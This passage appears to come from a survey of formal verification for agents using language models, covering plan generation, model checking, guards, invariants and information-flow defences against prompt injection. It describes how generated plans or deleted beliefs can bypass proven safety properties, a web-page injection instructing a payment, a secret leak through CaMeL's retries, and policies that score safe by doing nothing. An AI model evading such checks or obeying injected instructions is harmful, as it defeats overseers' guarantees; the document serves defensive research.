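Nothing in p4 makes the choice of direction random, despite the goal's name. If the interpreter always takes the first free direction in the order north, west, east, south, a robot on an open grid goes north to the edge and then west to the corner. Unless it has passed home by then, it alternates between one step east and one step west forever, or until one of those steps reaches home.

A robot that chose its moves truly at random would almost certainly reach home eventually on a connected grid. An ordinary model checker would still reject the progress property that the robot always reaches home, because in one possible trace it walks back and forth between two squares forever. Proving progress would require an assumption about the random choices or a checker that calculates probabilities.

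Ciatto and colleagues tested reactive generation on this one task, with five runs for each of four language models.

| Language model | Runs that reached home | Average number of plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 60% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.8 |

With only five runs, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 50%, and a single success is compatible with a rate as high as about 70%. A test this small, using older models, shows little about what language models can do now.

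Battistini's (2025) master's thesis, also called *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, reports a larger experiment that is more informative about the prompt. Battistini ran the same task 360 times. One version of the prompt left out the programmer's descriptions, another included them, and a third added remarks about the environment and how to use the actions.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
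|---|---|---|---|---|
| No descriptions | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Descriptions | 0% | 50% | 63% | 0% |
| Descriptions and remarks | 66% | 80% | 80% | 11% |

The programmer's text therefore mattered a great deal for these models. Engineers have to get it right too, although no model checker examines it.

### What happens to an earlier proof

Neither experiment tested whether the plans were safe. Suppose a similar robot patrols a floor with a staircase, and engineers have checked this library, which has one plan:

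```
+!patrol : free(Dir) ∧ ¬stairs(Dir) ← move(Dir); !patrol.
```

Property P is that the robot never moves in a direction where it believes there are stairs. The check passes because the only plan containing `move` tests for stairs first.

One day, boxes and people block every direction except the stairs. The plan does not apply, so under the original program the robot would stay where it is. With reactive generation, the agent asks for a new plan and gets:

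```
+!patrol : free(Dir) ← move(Dir); !patrol.
```

This plan meets all four constraints. Its trigger, belief and action are all familiar. The stairs count as free because there is no obstacle on them, so the robot moves onto them.

The engineers proved that every trace in Traces(L) satisfies P, where L is the original library and Traces(L) is everything the agent can do with it in the environment model E. Adding the new plan π gives Traces(L ∪ {π}), which also contains the trace in which the robot takes the stairs. The original result is still true, but it applies to an agent with library L, and the agent now running has library L ∪ {π}.

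The new plan also stays in the library after the boxes are gone. If the interpreter may choose any applicable plan, the robot could later take the stairs even when other directions are open. If the interpreter instead took the first applicable plan, as Gwendolen does, putting π last in the library would limit its use to cases where the original plan does not apply.

Reactive generation can undermine a proof even when nobody expects the old plans to change. Engineers may have relied on a goal failing, for instance to make the robot stop and call a person. If the robot requests a new plan instead, it may never make that call. A new plan can also break a progress property by looping forever while other work waits.

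### Properties that survive

Some guarantees do not depend on the plan library. In Ciatto and colleagues' grid, the `move` action fails if an obstacle or the edge is in the way, so no plan can put the robot inside an obstacle. Engineers could add a test for stairs to `move`, then prove once that the robot never moves onto the stairs, provided the sensor is right and `move` is the only way to move the robot.

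The test should read the sensor directly instead of the agent's beliefs, because generated plans can add, change and delete beliefs. Battistini's printed prompt gives removing `obstacle(north)` as an example of a permitted operation. If a generated plan removed `stairs(north)`, the original patrol plan could send the robot north onto the stairs. P would still hold, because the robot would not believe that there were stairs.

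The fourth constraint preserves another kind of guarantee. A robot with no action for opening doors can't open one, whatever its plans contain. This guarantee depends on which actions the robot has, so a single action that runs arbitrary computer commands would make it nearly worthless.

Engineers can also put the protection around a plan. In *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, Ferrando and Cardoso enclose selected plans in "safety shields", which detect and avoid violations while the plans run. Their later *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* extends the shields to respond to changes caused by other agents. A shield around the original patrol plan would not cover π, so the agent would have to shield each new plan before using it.

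### Checking a plan before admitting it

Properties that depend on the whole library need a new check. The agent could proceed as follows:

1. Suspend the goal that needs a plan, and keep the generated plans out of the library.
2. Request plans for any invented goals, until none are missing.
3. Check the enlarged library against E and P.
4. If the check passes, add the plans and resume the goal. Otherwise, send the counterexample to the language model for another attempt, or let the goal fail.

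The running agent then always uses a library that has passed. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that change their own tasks, so no change takes effect without a current proof. The paper describes rechecking the complete model after every change as a strong baseline, and possibly the right choice for small models.

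Unlike a check before deployment, a recheck has to cover the agent's current state as well as the program's usual starting state. The agent is already partway through its work, with beliefs and unfinished intentions that the old plan library produced.

In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) proposed rechecking Gwendolen agents when their actions stop working as expected. Their example is a Mars rover that has to collect a rock at one waypoint and analyse it at another. If its route becomes blocked, the rover detects the failure and uses an automated planner to find another route. If that doesn't work well enough, it learns a new description of what its action does, and the planner repairs the plan. AJPF can then check the repaired plan before the rover uses it. The proposal did not involve a language model, but a repaired plan raises the same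 problem as a plan generated by one.

Stringer and colleagues suggest that a full recheck may be unnecessary if the replacement achieves some or all of what the old action did. They leave the exact conditions to future research. Matching the old result is not enough, because a detour can end at the right waypoint after crossing ground that the rover must never enter. Stringer (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* that a replacement can also have an extra effect that prevents the next action in the plan.

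In the thesis, Stringer carried out much of the 2020 programme, including failure detection, learning and plan repair. In simulations, an average of 55% of agents still completed their missions after every available action had failed. But Stringer did not verify the repaired plans, and acknowledges not entirely meeting the objective of preserving safety properties. JaKtA and Stringer's system both show agents changing their plans during operation, but neither shows the recheck working.

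### Time and waiting

Speed is a serious obstacle. In Battistini's experiment, a language model responded in 1.5 seconds on average and 6 seconds at most. The satellite checks with AJPF took far longer, though they ran on older hardware, so checking a plan could be much slower than generating it.

Stringer also describes AJPF as slow and suggests rechecking while the agent is idle. This does not help an agent that needs the plan immediately, so the thesis discusses two ways to do the work in advance. Engineers could verify repairs for the failures they expect and let the agent choose among them. This would be fast but would not cover unexpected failures. Alternatively, they could check the program with placeholders that stand for any sequence of actions up to a certain length. Any repair within that length would then be acceptable, but the state space would probably be unwieldy, and engineers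 would have to write fail-safe plans for outcomes that can never occur.

Another option is to recheck only what a change affects. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) compares algorithms for rechecking plans after an agent adapts, and identifies the fastest for each kind of change and property. Deleting a choice that the agent can do without can't break a safety property, because it only removes traces. JaKtA's changes are harder to recheck because they add behaviour. Plan length also matters. Dantas and colleagues consider plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded environments manageable for current verifiers, and plans of 50 to 500 or more in open-ended settings out of reach.

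Ciatto and colleagues recommend that an agent waiting for a new plan suspend only the intention that needs it. The patrol robot could then keep responding to people around it. The check therefore has to include every way the new plan can interleave with the agent's other intentions.

The agent must also be safe while it waits for a plan, so before deployment engineers should check that it satisfies P even if no acceptable plan ever arrives. A robot on a flat floor can usually stand still, but an aircraft without an engine needs a landing plan that has already passed its checks and a deadline for switching to it. Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop where learning from failure would be unsafe, and give drones as an example.

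### Beliefs that nobody has defined

Step 3 requires a meaning for everything in the generated plans. In one of Battistini's runs, DeepSeek invented the belief `visited(Location)` and explained in English that it records where the agent has been. The prompt required DeepSeek's plans to use everything it invented, but none of them used this belief.

Suppose a plan did have `visited(Location)` as its condition. No sensor reports this belief, so it can become true only if some plan adds it. If none does, the plan never runs, and the check passes vacuously even if the plan's actions are dangerous. Those actions could then run if a later plan starts adding the belief. Engineers could let E switch the belief on and off at any moment, but this would cause false alarms. A stricter rule would reject any invented belief unless the plans specify when it becomes true and false.

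Invented goals are easier to define, because the plans for them determine what the agent does. But JaKtA requests a plan for such a goal only when the agent reaches it. If p3 goes into the library before p4 exists, the checker can't determine which direction the robot will take, so step 2 comes before the check. Repeated requests were also unreliable. Only eight of Battistini's 360 runs made more than one request, and none of those eight reached home.

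### Plans written in English

An agent from the University of Utah goes further by keeping its plans in ordinary language. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, tested it on questions that require web searches, files and calculation. One question asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his record pace. The plan includes these steps:

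- retrieve Kipchoge's pace, and store it as `denominator`;
- retrieve the distance to the Moon, and store it as `numerator`;
- divide one by the other;
- round the result.

The plan specifies which steps depend on which, so a checker could prove that the agent never rounds before dividing. It could prove little about what happens inside a step, because a language model carries out each step using web search, a file reader and a command line, and E would have to allow anything those tools can do. The remaining guarantees come from limits built into the tools, such as denying the command line permission to delete files.

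The agent checks each step after running it, but about 90% of these checks only confirm that a value with the expected name exists. Such a check would pass even if the agent stored the speed of light as `denominator`. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.0003561723 hours. With a plan saved from earlier runs, it answered 16.95, close to the expected 17.

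The agent answered 9.4% of 53 questions correctly in a single pass and 13.2% with up to three attempts. Lawton and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and attribute many of the failures to unreliable searches and poor use of tools, so these scores are weak evidence about the value of plans in English. The larger difficulty for verification is that a language model also reviews the library after every few tasks and may rewrite or remove plans. In JaKtA, an engineer could at least give a model checker the new plan. Here, editing a single sentence can change what a step does, and a checker couldn't work out the change because the step has no formal definition.

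## A language model that chooses every action, checked exactly: the Simula experiments

An agent with a language model in its loop can be model-checked, although the University of Utah's agent might suggest otherwise. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo tested agents in which a language model chooses every action, and computed the exact probability that each agent would fail.

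### From a state to an action

The environment model in these checks is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a starting state and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every possible next state, regardless of earlier states and actions. A policy, as in LMPlan, is a function π from states to actions.

One of the environments, Frozen Lake, is a grid of 16 cells:

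| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (frisbee) |

The agent has to reach the frisbee without falling through a hole. It can try to go up, down, left or right, but the ice is slippery. It goes the way it chose about a third of the time, and otherwise slips to either side with equal probability. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

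The policy combines three functions:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The function I turns the state s into a prompt containing the rules, the agent's cell and a request for the name of one action. The language model f returns an answer, and the function O searches it for a valid action. If there isn't one, O uses a default action or reports an error.

Simula's tool builds a formal model of the agent and its environment as follows:

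1. It asks the language model for an action in the starting state.
2. It looks up every state that this action could lead to.
3. It repeats these steps for each state it has not seen before, until there are none left.

Suppose the language model's answer for cell 0 is "down". The agent may move to cell 4, slip sideways to cell 1, or slip against the edge and stay in cell 0. The tool then queries the language model about cells 1 and 4, and it never queries it about a cell that the agent can't reach.

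The result is a Markov chain, in which there are no choices left, only probabilities. The tool passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Write xₛ for the probability of eventually falling into a hole from state s. This is 1 in a hole, and 0 in any state from which the agent can't reach one. In every other state,

xₛ = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · xₛ′

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Solving these equations gives x₀, the chance that an agent starting in cell 0 falls in.

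### Results in three environments

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on an ordinary computer and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in the same environment.

| Policy | Chance of falling in | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 39 | 15,276 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 38 | 13 s |
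| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 | 39 | 3 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 39 | 14 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 s |
| Trained baseline | 0.18 | 14 | 34 | under 1 s |

The baseline reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17, or about 0.82, which is the highest any policy can achieve under these rules.

In the second environment, a taxi must avoid running out of fuel. Llama, Gemma 3n and Mistral were certain to run out, while DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and the baseline never did. In the third, a trader must avoid losing all its money and stocks. Llama had a 0.15 probability of bankruptcy, and the two Gemma models, Mistral and the baseline had none. The check on DeepSeek-R1 did not finish within the five-hour limit.

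The language model accounts for most of the running time. The largest chain, for Llama in the stock market, had 691 states and took 678 seconds, or about a second per state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on the frozen lake.

These scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now, because the models were small even for 2025 and Gross and colleagues wanted to show that the check was feasible, not to find good prompts or policies.

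### The agent that never fell in

Mistral's score of 0 looks like the best result on the frozen lake. The paper does not list Mistral's answers, but we can infer them from the size of the chain. Suppose the answer is always "up". The agent can't leave the top row by going up, and its slips only take it left or right, so it can reach only cells 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each corner cell has two possible next states (staying put or moving one cell along) and each middle cell has three, which makes 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 transitions between four states, as in the table. Under the printed rules, no other policy reaches exactly four cells with no risk of falling in.

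The shortest path from cell 0 to cell 15 passes through seven cells, so four states cannot include one. Mistral's policy was therefore safe but useless, like the landing program that waits forever. Gross and colleagues could have found this by also using Storm to compute the probability of reaching the frisbee, which is 0.

The same caution applies to the taxi results. The prompt described only the taxi's position and fuel and offered only the four moves, without mentioning passengers. A model could get a perfect score by driving back and forth to the petrol station. Likewise, a model acting as the trader could avoid bankruptcy by never buying or selling.

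### Replacing the language model with a table

The results hold under five conditions:

- there are few enough reachable states to ask about each one;
- the action depends only on the current state, with no memory of earlier ones;
- the same prompt always gets the same answer;
- the model, the prompt and the surrounding software stay as they were during the check;
- the MDP describes the real environment correctly.

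The last condition is stricter here than for AJPF, where an over-approximation is enough. A probability such as 0.18 changes if the agent slips on the ice half the time instead of two-thirds of the time. A probability of 0 is less sensitive to the slip rate. For example, an agent that always goes up never falls in, however often it slips sideways.

When the first four conditions hold, the agent no longer needs the language model. To build the Markov chain, the tool has already queried the language model for an action in every state the agent can reach. An engineer can save these actions in a table, with at most 17 rows for the frozen lake and 691 for Llama's trader, and have the agent look up each action there instead. The agent behaves exactly as before but responds faster, and the third and fourth conditions no longer matter because it doesn't query a model that could return a different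 action.

This turns runtime use of the language model into design-time use, with the table as its product. The Simula experiments therefore show that an agent with a language model in its loop can be model-checked, but the method works only where the agent could run without the model after the check.

The landing example, with its eight combinations of beliefs, would need a table of eight rows. If the prompt also included a free-text message of 1,000 tokens from air traffic control, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. Most are nonsense, but to leave them out, an engineer has to define which messages can arrive. If a program first reduces each message to a few fields, the table becomes small again, but the program can extract the wrong values, as with the insurer's patient charts.

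Memory causes a similar explosion. If the prompt includes everything the agent has seen so far, the table needs a row for each history instead of each state. With eight possible observations per step, there are more than 10¹⁸ histories after 20 steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies agents controlled by neural networks that carry information from one step to the next. It proves that no algorithm can decide every property with an unlimited time horizon for such agents, although its methods do prove some of these properties. The impossibility proof concerns systems with real-valued states. A language model reads a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs, but far too many to list.

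### Why repeatable answers are not enough

Gross and colleagues set the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. A seed controls the random choice of tokens but, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, it does not control small numerical differences in the calculations before that choice. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests it is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

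The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that always adds the numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

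An agent that engineers checked on a quiet test machine could therefore act differently on a busy server. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used inference systems in the modes meant to prevent this. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the models in Simula's tests, every configuration sometimes gave different scores for the next token when the researchers changed how the server handled the request. Different scores don't always lead to a different token. The researchers then built their own system and proved that it always computes the same scores for the same prompt, assuming that the compiler and hardware behave as expected. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

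A model's output can also depend on the hardware and the date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, made one major part of the calculation identical on three generations of Nvidia chips. While testing this, they noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 adds the current date to the prompt. In tests that ran past midnight, this alone created apparent differences between chips on up to 37.6% of prompts. If the prompt contains a hidden date, the action no longer depends only on the state, and a check like Simula's would need a table with a row for every state on every day.

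A perfectly repeatable model can still be unsafe, for example if it always sends the agent into the nearest hole. Qin and colleagues similarly note that a system that always returns the same meaningless token is perfectly deterministic. If a model is repeatable, one query per prompt is enough to learn what it will do. But the answer for one cell doesn't reveal the answer for another, so someone still has to query every prompt the agent can reach and check the resulting behaviour against the specification.

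### What a model update changes

A check on one version of a model does not carry over to the next, because a single changed answer can reverse the result. Suppose an update changes the always-up policy in one of its four cells, so that the model answers "left" in cell 1. From cell 1, the agent then has a one-in-three chance of slipping down into the hole in cell 5. Otherwise it moves to cell 0 or stays where it is, but it keeps returning to cell 1 and facing the same risk until it falls in. Its chance of eventually falling in rises from 0 to 1.

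Engineers who call a model over the internet may not know when it has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and compared the probabilities of the first token in the answer. This method can detect one step of additional training, and it found 37 changes, 34 of them in services running open models. Some may have come from new hardware or software instead of new weights, but either kind of change could invalidate a check.

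Version names offer limited protection against unannounced model changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek replaced the model behind `deepseek-chat` several times without changing the name. They examined nine providers and found that none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety evaluations.

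Deploying the table avoids this problem. An engineer who needs the live model can keep a private copy of an open model, keep the software and hardware unchanged, and repeat the check before any update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic tests that block an update if it falls below set standards. Such tests would catch the changed answer in cell 1 only if they included cell 1. For agents as small as Simula's, repeating the whole check is better, since even the 691-state trader took only about 11 minutes to check.

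### Bounds on random answers

Verification does not strictly require repeatable answers. If the language model chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chance of moving from s to s′ is

Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the actions. Storm can check this chain just as easily. Gross and colleagues did not do so because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, did not report token probabilities at the time.

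With four possible actions, the checker needs four probabilities per state. If the model can answer with any text, the checker has to add up the probabilities of a huge number of answers. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), the same researchers keep only the most probable tokens at each step and combine the rest into a single "anything else" state. For one of the Gemma models, three tokens were enough, on average, to cover 90% of the probability. Following three tokens at each of ten steps gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 answers instead of 10⁵⁰. But if each step covers exactly 90%, ten steps cover only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves the other 65% unchecked.

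A partial search like this can bound the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of p, and the unexplored answers have a total of u, the true probability lies between p and p + u. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) make this bound explicit in a later paper, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, and apply it to a small model that plans manufacturing steps. One version got every test case right when it always took the most probable token, but on average 9.3% of its probability went to answers too unlikely for the search to follow. Some of these answers may be good plans, but a system that samples tokens according to their probabilities could produce any of them, and the test score does not cover them.

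BEAVER, a tool from the University of Illinois (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer by one token and adds all the possible continuations to its list. A separate program checks whether each finished answer is acceptable. Suppose the aircraft must not choose the field. After some searching, finished answers that choose the road have a total probability of 0.90, those that choose the field 0.06, and unfinished answers 0.04. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 0.90 and 0.94. An engineer can stop the search at any time and still have a correct range.

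Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They classed a prompt as safe if the probability of an acceptable answer was at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. In a test on insecure code with Qwen3-4B, BEAVER classed 103 of 300 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, leaving 143 undecided. Random sampling with the same amount of computation classed only 85 as risky and 32 as safe. The difference was larger for toxic text, where BEAVER found 281 risky prompts for Gemma 3 12B and sampling found 52.

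Each prompt took about two minutes, although the answers were at most 32 tokens long. Longer answers take more work because there are more possible answers to explore. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial services. Its results apply only to the weights, prompts and sampling settings that it examined.

Small risks also accumulate over an agent's run. If every call has at least a 0.9 probability of an acceptable answer, the guaranteed probability that 20 calls are all acceptable is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. To get a useful guarantee over a long run, engineers would need a much stricter threshold for every prompt the agent might send. Wadhwa and colleagues also use random samples of prompts to estimate what share is risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy test were risky for each model. Such an estimate applies to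 a deployed agent only if the agent's prompts come from the same distribution as the sample.

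## Proofs that hold whatever the language model answers

Simula's tables and BEAVER's bounds apply only to the language models that the researchers queried. A proof can cover every language model if it makes no assumption about the answers. To write such a proof, engineers replace the language model in their formal model of the system with a component that may return any permitted answer at any call. The resulting formal model is called an arbitrary-answer model. The surrounding program determines which answers are permitted, for example by accepting only the names of landing sites and treating everything else as no answer.

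### Why a looser model is enough

Write R for the real system, R* for the same system with the replacement component, and Traces(R) for everything R can do. P is a set of traces, as before. The argument has three lines:

1. Traces(R) ⊆ Traces(R*)
2. Traces(R*) ⊆ P
3. Therefore Traces(R) ⊆ P

The first line says that every trace of R is also a trace of R*. It holds because the two systems start in the same state and differ in only one component. Whenever the language model in R returns an answer, the component in R* may return the same one, so R* can take the same step. R* can therefore reproduce any trace of R step by step. A model checker establishes the second line, that every trace of R* is in P, by exploring R*. The third line, that every trace of R is in P, follows from the first two.

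These proofs don't depend on how the language model arrives at its answers, which may be affected by the whole conversation, random sampling, server load or an unannounced update from the provider. The checker doesn't need the prompts either. In the previous case, a 1,000-token message from air traffic control made the table of answers impossibly large, but here it adds nothing to R* if only the language model reads it.

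The permitted answers must include "no answer", because a real call can fail or hang. If the component in R* always replied, R would have traces that R* lacks, and the first line would be false.

Like the search robots' environment models, R* can cause false alarms. Suppose the checker finds a trace of R* in which the component answers "field" and the aircraft lands among people. A real language model may never give that answer when the prompt mentions people in the field, and then the violation exists only in R*. An engineer can send the language model the prompt from that trace. If it gives the bad answer, the violation is confirmed, but even a thousand good answers would not rule it out, because a slightly different prompt or a later version of the language model could produce the bad one. Engineers usually remove such false alarms by making the loose model more precise. For R*, that would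 require a proven fact about the language model, and it is normally easier to change the program so that the bad answer has no effect.

The argument also covers only requirements that every trace must satisfy. For example, if R* satisfies EF landed, then some sequence of answers leads to a landing, but the real language model may never produce that sequence.

### A guard and a fallback for the landing choice

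Suppose the aircraft with two possible sites uses a language model to choose between them. The program lists the sites it believes the aircraft can reach and accepts only a name on that list. P is the same property as in the AJPF check, that the aircraft never lands where it believes there are people if it believes another available site is empty.

| Field reachable | People in field | People on road | Permitted answers | Answer that violates P |
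|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | field, road | none |
| yes | no | yes | field, road | road |
| yes | yes | no | field, road | field |
| yes | yes | yes | field, road | none |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | road | none |

The last row stands for four belief states, so there are twelve combinations of beliefs and answers. Two of them violate P. In both, the field is reachable and there are people at exactly one site.

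A guard can reject those two answers before they reach the flight controls. It rejects "field" if there are people in the field and the road is empty, and "road" if there are people on the road and the field is reachable and empty. The checker then explores the ten remaining combinations and finds no violation. This proves the safety property for every language model, including one that an attacker controls. The proof still concerns the aircraft's beliefs and assumes they do not change between the guard's check and the landing.

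The guard does not ensure that the aircraft lands. If there are people in the field and the road is empty, the model may keep answering "field" forever, and the guard will reject it each time. Explaining the rejection in the next prompt may help in practice, but in R* the component's answer need not change in response. Engineers also can't take for granted that a good answer will eventually come, because that would be an assumption about the model, and a model that always picks its most probable token can keep giving the same wrong answer to the same prompt. Guards can also stop agents from finishing their work in experiments. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely and correctly in most settings.

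A fixed fallback would solve the problem for the aircraft. The program could stop asking the language model after three rejections and run the repaired landing program that AJPF has already checked. A call that takes longer than two seconds would count as a rejection. Each call would then either settle the choice of site or add one rejection, so the aircraft would have a site within about six seconds, whatever the language model does. It would eventually land if the flight controls carry out the command, which is the same kind of assumption as in the satellite checks. Eight belief states and four possible rejection counts would give the checker only 32 combinations to explore before the landing.

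The fallback needs its own check, because a rule that always uses the road would also restore progress but would violate P whenever the road has people on it and the field is reachable and empty.

In six of the eight belief states, only one answer passes the guard. In the other two, the field is reachable and the two sites are both empty or both occupied, so the language model has a choice. The proofs do not cover how well it chooses. For example, the answer "road" satisfies P even with two people in the field and forty on the road.

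### Agents that propose changes to a shared record

The landing guard checks one action by one agent. Several agents can each take a harmless action and still cause a violation together. Suppose a system has a budget of $100,000, and one agent tries to spend $45,000 while another tries to spend $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. If each agent checks only its own spending, both purchases may go through.

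This example comes from Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, which introduces an architecture called Agentic Redux. An ontology is a formal description of the things, processes and roles in a field of work, such as billing for drug tests. Each agent sees only its part of a shared record and may call a language model before proposing a change. A "meta-agent", which in this case is ordinary code, sees the whole record and handles one proposal at a time:

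1. It calculates the state that the proposal would produce.
2. It tests that state against each invariant (a condition that must always hold), such as total spending of at most $100,000.
3. If every invariant holds, it adopts the new state. Otherwise it keeps the old one, and either rejects the proposal or passes it to a person.
4. It adds the decision to a permanent log, along with the first invariant that failed, if any.

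To cover every possible run, Sterling collects everything unpredictable in a run into one sequence, the oracle trace ω. It contains each language-model response, tool result, random number and clock reading, and the order in which the agents take turns. For a given ω, the run is completely determined. Sterling's theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the invariants, then so does every state the system reaches, for every ω. Allowing every ω has the same effect as letting the component in R* return anything at each call.

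The proof is by induction. The starting state satisfies the invariants. Each later step either leaves the record unchanged or replaces it with a state that has just passed every test, so every step preserves the invariants.

The meta-agent tests the resulting state, so a bug in the code that calculates an action's effects cannot make it adopt a state that breaks an invariant. The drawback is that an invariant cannot refer to the action or to the previous state. A rule such as "warn people before landing among them" works only if the record has a field that stores whether a warning has gone out.

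Sterling does let a person break the invariants. When the meta-agent passes a proposal to someone, that person may adopt any state, so the extended theorem assumes that every human decision preserves the invariants. The printed rules also imply that if someone overrides the limit and approves total spending of $105,000, every later proposal that leaves the total above the limit fails the same test, even if the proposal has nothing to do with money.

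The theorem concerns the record, and Sterling relies on other software to record outside events faithfully. In the billing example, a public insurer in Arizona covers three detailed drug tests in 90 days for patients who have gone more than 90 days without a positive result. After a relapse, it covers only one every seven days. Once the relapse is in the record, the meta-agent can block a claim for a second test in the same week. If a language model misreads the lab report and the relapse is never recorded, the claim passes every check.

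Agentic Redux also uses language models at design time. A person writes the ontology, but Sterling has a language model derive the agents' roles and the invariants from it and turn both into code. The problems with generated specifications therefore apply here too, because the meta-agent enforces a badly written invariant as strictly as a good one. Sterling suggests following a patient through the whole process and looking for forbidden changes that no invariant blocks. A language model also wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs. Sterling caught errors in earlier versions, and the induction above is short enough for a reader to check by hand.

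### Where the data came from

Invariants do not prevent every harmful action. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page to "send $50 to this account", the payment does not violate the budget invariant, because $50 is well within the budget. The payment is wrong because the account number came from a stranger's web page.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language that tracks where data comes from. Every value carries a label, which can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A value computed from others inherits their labels. A conversation with a language model also takes on the labels of everything sent to the model, and passes them to every later answer, including any code in the answer.

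In the example, the text of the web page is labeled "untrusted". If the agent puts that text into a prompt, any account number in the reply is also untrusted, and passing it to a payment tool that requires trusted arguments stops the program. To keep the page's text out of the main conversation, the agent can read the page in a separate conversation and return only the value it needs, which is still labeled untrusted.

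The main theorem is a form of noninterference. If two runs of one program differ only in their untrusted inputs, the trusted results must have the same probabilities in both, apart from differences caused by runs that stop early or never finish. Likewise, two runs that differ only in their secrets must give the same public results, with the same exception.

To state the exception exactly, write μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) for the probabilities of a visible result q in the two cases. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ν(q), adding up to at most 1, such that

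μ₀(q) ≤ ν(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ν(q) for every q.

Suppose the agent pays Ann with probability 0.9 when the web page is honest, and otherwise stops. If a hostile page reduces the probability of paying Ann to 0.6 by making the agent stop more often, ν(Ann) = 0.9 satisfies both conditions. If the hostile page instead made the agent pay Bob with probability 0.6, the total of ν would have to be at least 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the theorem rules this out. When both versions always finish, their probabilities must be identical.

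The three-line argument about R and R* could not establish this, because noninterference compares two runs and is therefore not a set of traces. Suppose an agent includes a secret bank balance in a prompt and publishes the model's one-word answer. In R*, both "yes" and "no" are possible whatever the balance is, so it appears to have no influence, but a real language model could answer "yes" exactly when the balance is high. Garby and colleagues avoid this mistake by describing a language model by the probabilities of its answers, comparing two runs with the same model, and proving the result for every such model. In the example, the answer would inherit the label "secret", and a check would block its publication.

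The guarantee that untrusted data cannot influence protected actions depends on several conditions:

- the people who write the tools label every data source correctly;
- every tool that needs protection checks the labels of its arguments;
- the agent's code does not use `endorse`, a command that marks untrusted data as trusted;
- no untracked software surrounds the program and exploits the exception for runs that stop.

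Garby and colleagues found a violation of the last condition in CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether CaMeL's checks block a program. CaMeL restarts blocked programs from ordinary Python code that does not track labels, so an attacker could repeat the leak to extract the whole secret. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the tracked program. The Lean proofs cover the interpreter that runs the agents, but not the network call to the language model.

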